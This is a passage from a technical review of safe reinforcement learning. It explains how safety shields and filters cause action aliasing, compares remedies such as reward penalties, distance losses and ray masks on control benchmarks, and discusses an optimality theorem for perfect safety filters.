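The loss matters because of the way many algorithms learn. An actor-critic algorithm trains a policy (the actor) and a critic that predicts total future reward. If the policy is deterministic, the algorithm shifts the policy's action in the direction that increases the critic's prediction. The engineer can place the projection in one of two places.

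If the projection is part of the *environment*, the critic rates proposed actions. A perfect critic gives every proposal from 0 to 4 the same value, so its slope there is zero and the policy has no direction in which to improve. If the projection is part of the *policy*, the critic rates only executed actions, and the algorithm uses the chain rule:

change in value per change in proposal = (change in value per change in executed action) × (change in executed action per change in proposal)

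The second factor is zero for every proposal below 4.

When an action has several components, projection can cancel small changes in some and preserve them in others. Suppose an action (a₁, a₂) is safe if a₁ ≤ 0.5. Projection moves (0.9, 0.2) to (0.5, 0.2), so a small change in a₁ has no effect, while a small change in a₂ still has its full effect. If safety also requires a₂ ≤ 0.5, projection moves (0.9, 0.8) to the corner (0.5, 0.5), and small changes in either component have no effect.

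Markgraf and colleagues prove that, for a convex safe action set, the best achievable return is the same for both positions of the projection. They also prove that stochastic policies, which draw each action from a probability distribution, receive identical updates in both versions if the critic evaluates only states and the starting weights and settings are the same. Such a critic doesn't take actions as input, so it makes no difference whether the action is recorded before or after the projection.

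Deterministic policies behave differently. In the environment version, the critic is an approximation, and its errors can leave a slope that happens to help. In the policy version, the zero slope is exact regardless of the critic's quality, so Markgraf and colleagues expected aliasing to do more damage there. They tested three remedies.

- **Reward penalty.** In the environment version, the reward falls by w times the squared size of the correction. With w = 1, a proposal of 3 costs 1 point and a proposal of 0 costs 16, so the critic slopes toward the safe range again.
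- **Distance loss.** In the policy version, a penalty in the reward would not remove the zero factor. The algorithm instead adds the squared correction directly to the quantity it minimizes. This accounts only for the present step and moves proposals no further than the edge of the safe set.
- **Penalty critic.** A second critic predicts all future penalties from the proposed action. It can also move the policy into the interior of the safe set, where later corrections are less likely.

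The tests used a pendulum, a quadrotor, a point robot that navigates around obstacles, and an energy system with a battery and a heat pump. The table gives average returns for TD3, an algorithm with a deterministic policy, over seven training runs with ten evaluations each. Values closer to zero are better.

| Task | Environment | Policy | Environment, reward penalty | Policy, distance loss | Policy, penalty critic |
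|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −10.5 | −13.2 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −66.3 | −42.8 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −51.3 | −32.7 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Energy system | −16.1 | −26.5 | −18.7 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, the policy version did clearly worse than the environment version on three of the four tasks, as the theory predicts, and several of its runs failed to converge. With a remedy, it matched or beat the environment version. The distance loss worked best in navigation, where the best safe action usually lies on the edge of the safe set. Each remedy's result is the best of four values of w, and returns varied widely between runs (the standard deviation in navigation was about 20), so these results are somewhat inflated. The policy version also took 3.6 to 12.5 times as long to train, because it has to differentiate the projection at every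 update.

The weight w of the reward penalty must be chosen carefully. With A2C, which uses a stochastic policy, the penalty raised the pendulum's return from −177 to −25 at the best weight. In navigation, the return was −19.5 without a penalty, −22.0 with w = 0.1 and −56.1 with w = 2.

These experiments also show that training with a shield does not by itself produce a policy that is safe without one. In the environment version with TD3, the shield corrected the trained quadrotor policy about 194 times per run. A reward penalty with w = 2 reduced this to 46, still too many to remove the shield.

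Aliasing does not fully explain how the choice of shield affects learning. A random or fixed replacement does not depend on the proposal, so it erases the differences between *all* unsafe proposals, not only those that map to the same boundary point. Yet random replacement did better than projection in the earlier benchmark, possibly because it lets the agent experience the whole safe range.

### Passing exact gradients through the safeguard

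Most reinforcement learning algorithms estimate from samples how the reward depends on the action. A differentiable simulator can calculate this dependence directly by applying the chain rule backward through the equations of motion. The safeguard sits between the policy and the simulator, so the calculation must pass through it too.

Walter and colleagues study two safeguards for this setting. For projection onto a zonotope of safe actions, they prove that the matrix of derivatives has full rank when the proposed action is safe and loses rank when it is unsafe, provided the projection is differentiable there and meets a standard regularity condition. This rank loss is the form action aliasing takes when gradients are exact. If the reward improves only in a direction the projection removes, the policy can stay stuck indefinitely.

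The alternative, the *ray mask*, moves every action in a straight line toward the center of the safe set, scaling its distance from the center so that the edge of the allowed range maps to the edge of the safe range. In the car example, the safe center is 4.5 m/s². Below that, the allowed range extends 4.5 m/s² and the safe range 0.5 m/s², so the linear ray mask divides distances by nine. A proposed acceleration of 3 m/s², which is 1.5 m/s² below the center, moves to 0.17 m/s² below it.

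Walter and colleagues prove that, if the safe action set is convex, the ray mask keeps the derivative matrix at full rank wherever the mask is differentiable, except very close to the center. But the mask also changes actions that were already safe, so they add a hyperbolic version that uses tanh to change those actions less.

| Safeguard | Proposal 3 becomes | Proposal 4 becomes | Change per unit change at 3 |
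|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0 |
| Linear ray mask | 4.33 | 4.44 | 0.11 |
| Hyperbolic ray mask | 4.002 | 4.12 | 0.01 |

The hyperbolic version behaves almost like projection and loses nearly as much of the gradient, so Walter and colleagues combine it with the distance loss. They also tried ignoring the safeguard in the backward calculation, as if the proposed action had been executed unchanged. This works if the action with the highest reward is safe, but otherwise the policy can settle on the wrong part of the safe set's boundary. Suppose the safe set is a square from −1 to 1 in both components and the reward is highest at (4, 2). The best safe action is the corner (1, 1), but the policy would converge to (1, 0.5), where the line from the center to (4, 2) leaves the square.

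The experiments used a pendulum, a quadrotor and an energy system, with ten seeds each. Without safeguards, the gradient-based algorithm SHAC found the best policies for the pendulum and the quadrotor, while PPO did best on the energy system, whose heavy noise probably made exact gradients less useful. Walter and colleagues report that safeguarded training matched or outperformed unsafe training in both the final return and the number of simulation steps needed. They leave runs that never converged out of the averages and count them separately.

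### When a filter still allows the best safe policy

Aliasing can slow learning, but that does not mean that a filter lowers the return an agent can eventually reach. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that under certain conditions it does not. Their theorem requires a *perfect* filter, which has two properties in every state of the largest possible safe set:

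1. Whatever the agent proposes, the executed action keeps the system in that set.
2. If the proposed action already does so, the filter leaves it unchanged.

Training must also start inside the safe set, rewards must be bounded, and the dynamics, rewards and filter must not change over time. The filter used in training must also be on at deployment.

The proof compares two decision problems. In one, the agent may choose only safe actions. In the other, it may propose anything and the filter corrects it. For the car, the first problem offers braking rates from 4 to 5 m/s². The second offers proposals from 0 to 5, but the executed rates are again exactly those from 4 to 5. The best choice in each state is therefore equally good in both problems, and both have the same Bellman equation:

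V(x) = max over safe actions of { reward + γ · expected V(next state) }

With a discount factor γ below 1, this equation has only one solution, so the best return in the filtered problem equals the best safe return. If a policy's return in the filtered problem is within ε of the best, the executed policy's return is within ε of the best safe return.

The theorem also covers convergence, but only for algorithms already proven to converge on ordinary decision problems. The filtered problem is one of these, so the existing proofs still apply. The theorem does not bound how long learning takes or guarantee that other algorithms converge, so it is consistent with the failed runs of Markgraf and colleagues.

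Oh and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated problems. In one, a small car had to drive to a goal between pillars, and in the other it had to circle quickly inside a square wall. They trained a fallback policy and a safety value function with reinforcement learning, and built two filters from them. The value-based filter uses only the learned value. The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and accepts the action only if the car safely comes to a stop.

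The rollout-based filter allowed no violations over five seeds, with 100,000 training steps on the first task and 150,000 on the second. The value-based filter allowed some, but fewer than constrained policy optimization or soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for which a violation simply ended the run. Both filtered agents reached returns at least as high as SAC's. On the circling task, the agent with the rollout-based filter learned fastest and earned the highest return, probably because the filter prevented many useless runs into the wall.

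The count of zero violations covers only task training. Before that, the fallback policy trained for 2 million steps in the simulator, 13 to 20 times as many as the task policy, and the totals exclude any crashes in that phase. Oh and colleagues also chose the value-based filter's threshold for each task by comparing returns and violations. Neither filter was perfect in the theorem's sense, so the experiment shows that approximate filters can work well but does not test the theorem.

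### Which results apply to which shield

Any valid shield keeps training safe, regardless of the learning algorithm or how the engineer computed the safe set. Aliasing is nearly as general, since it arises whenever a shield maps many proposed actions to the same executed action.

Optimality depends on the safe set. An exact Hamilton-Jacobi value function gives the largest safe set, so a discrete-time filter that intervenes only when a proposed action could lead out of that set is perfect in the sense of Oh and colleagues. Smoother filters that limit how fast the value may fall are not perfect, because they also change safe actions. A filter that uses a learned value function can fail to use the largest safe set or to intervene only when an action could lead out of it.

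A polynomial-zonotope shield rejects some safe actions, so it is not perfect either. But the same proof gives a weaker result for any fixed filter that leaves its own verified actions unchanged. The agent can still reach the best return among policies that use only verified actions, so any loss comes entirely from the safe actions the filter rejects. For example, if the shield makes the car brake half a meter too early, an agent that would get a higher return by braking later will never learn to use that half meter.

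The theorem requires a fixed shield, which excludes some practical ones. A shield that falls back on its previous plan when the solver runs out of time can respond differently to the same proposal in the same state. In traffic, the response also depends on the other cars. To restore the theorem's conditions, the engineer would have to include the stored plan, the remaining computing time and the surrounding traffic in the state.

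The results on differentiable safeguards hold only if the set of safe actions is convex, and under polynomial-zonotope constraints it usually isn't. The closest safe action can then jump, as it does for the robot heading for a post, and it has no derivative at the jump. The shield could instead use a large convex part of the safe region, as Kochdumper and colleagues suggest for faster computation, but the agent would then never learn to pass the post on the other side in that state. A Hamilton-Jacobi filter often avoids the problem. If the dynamics are linear in the action and the value function is smooth at the current state, the condition on the worst-case rate of change is a single linear inequality, so the safe actions form a convex set whenever the allowed actions do.
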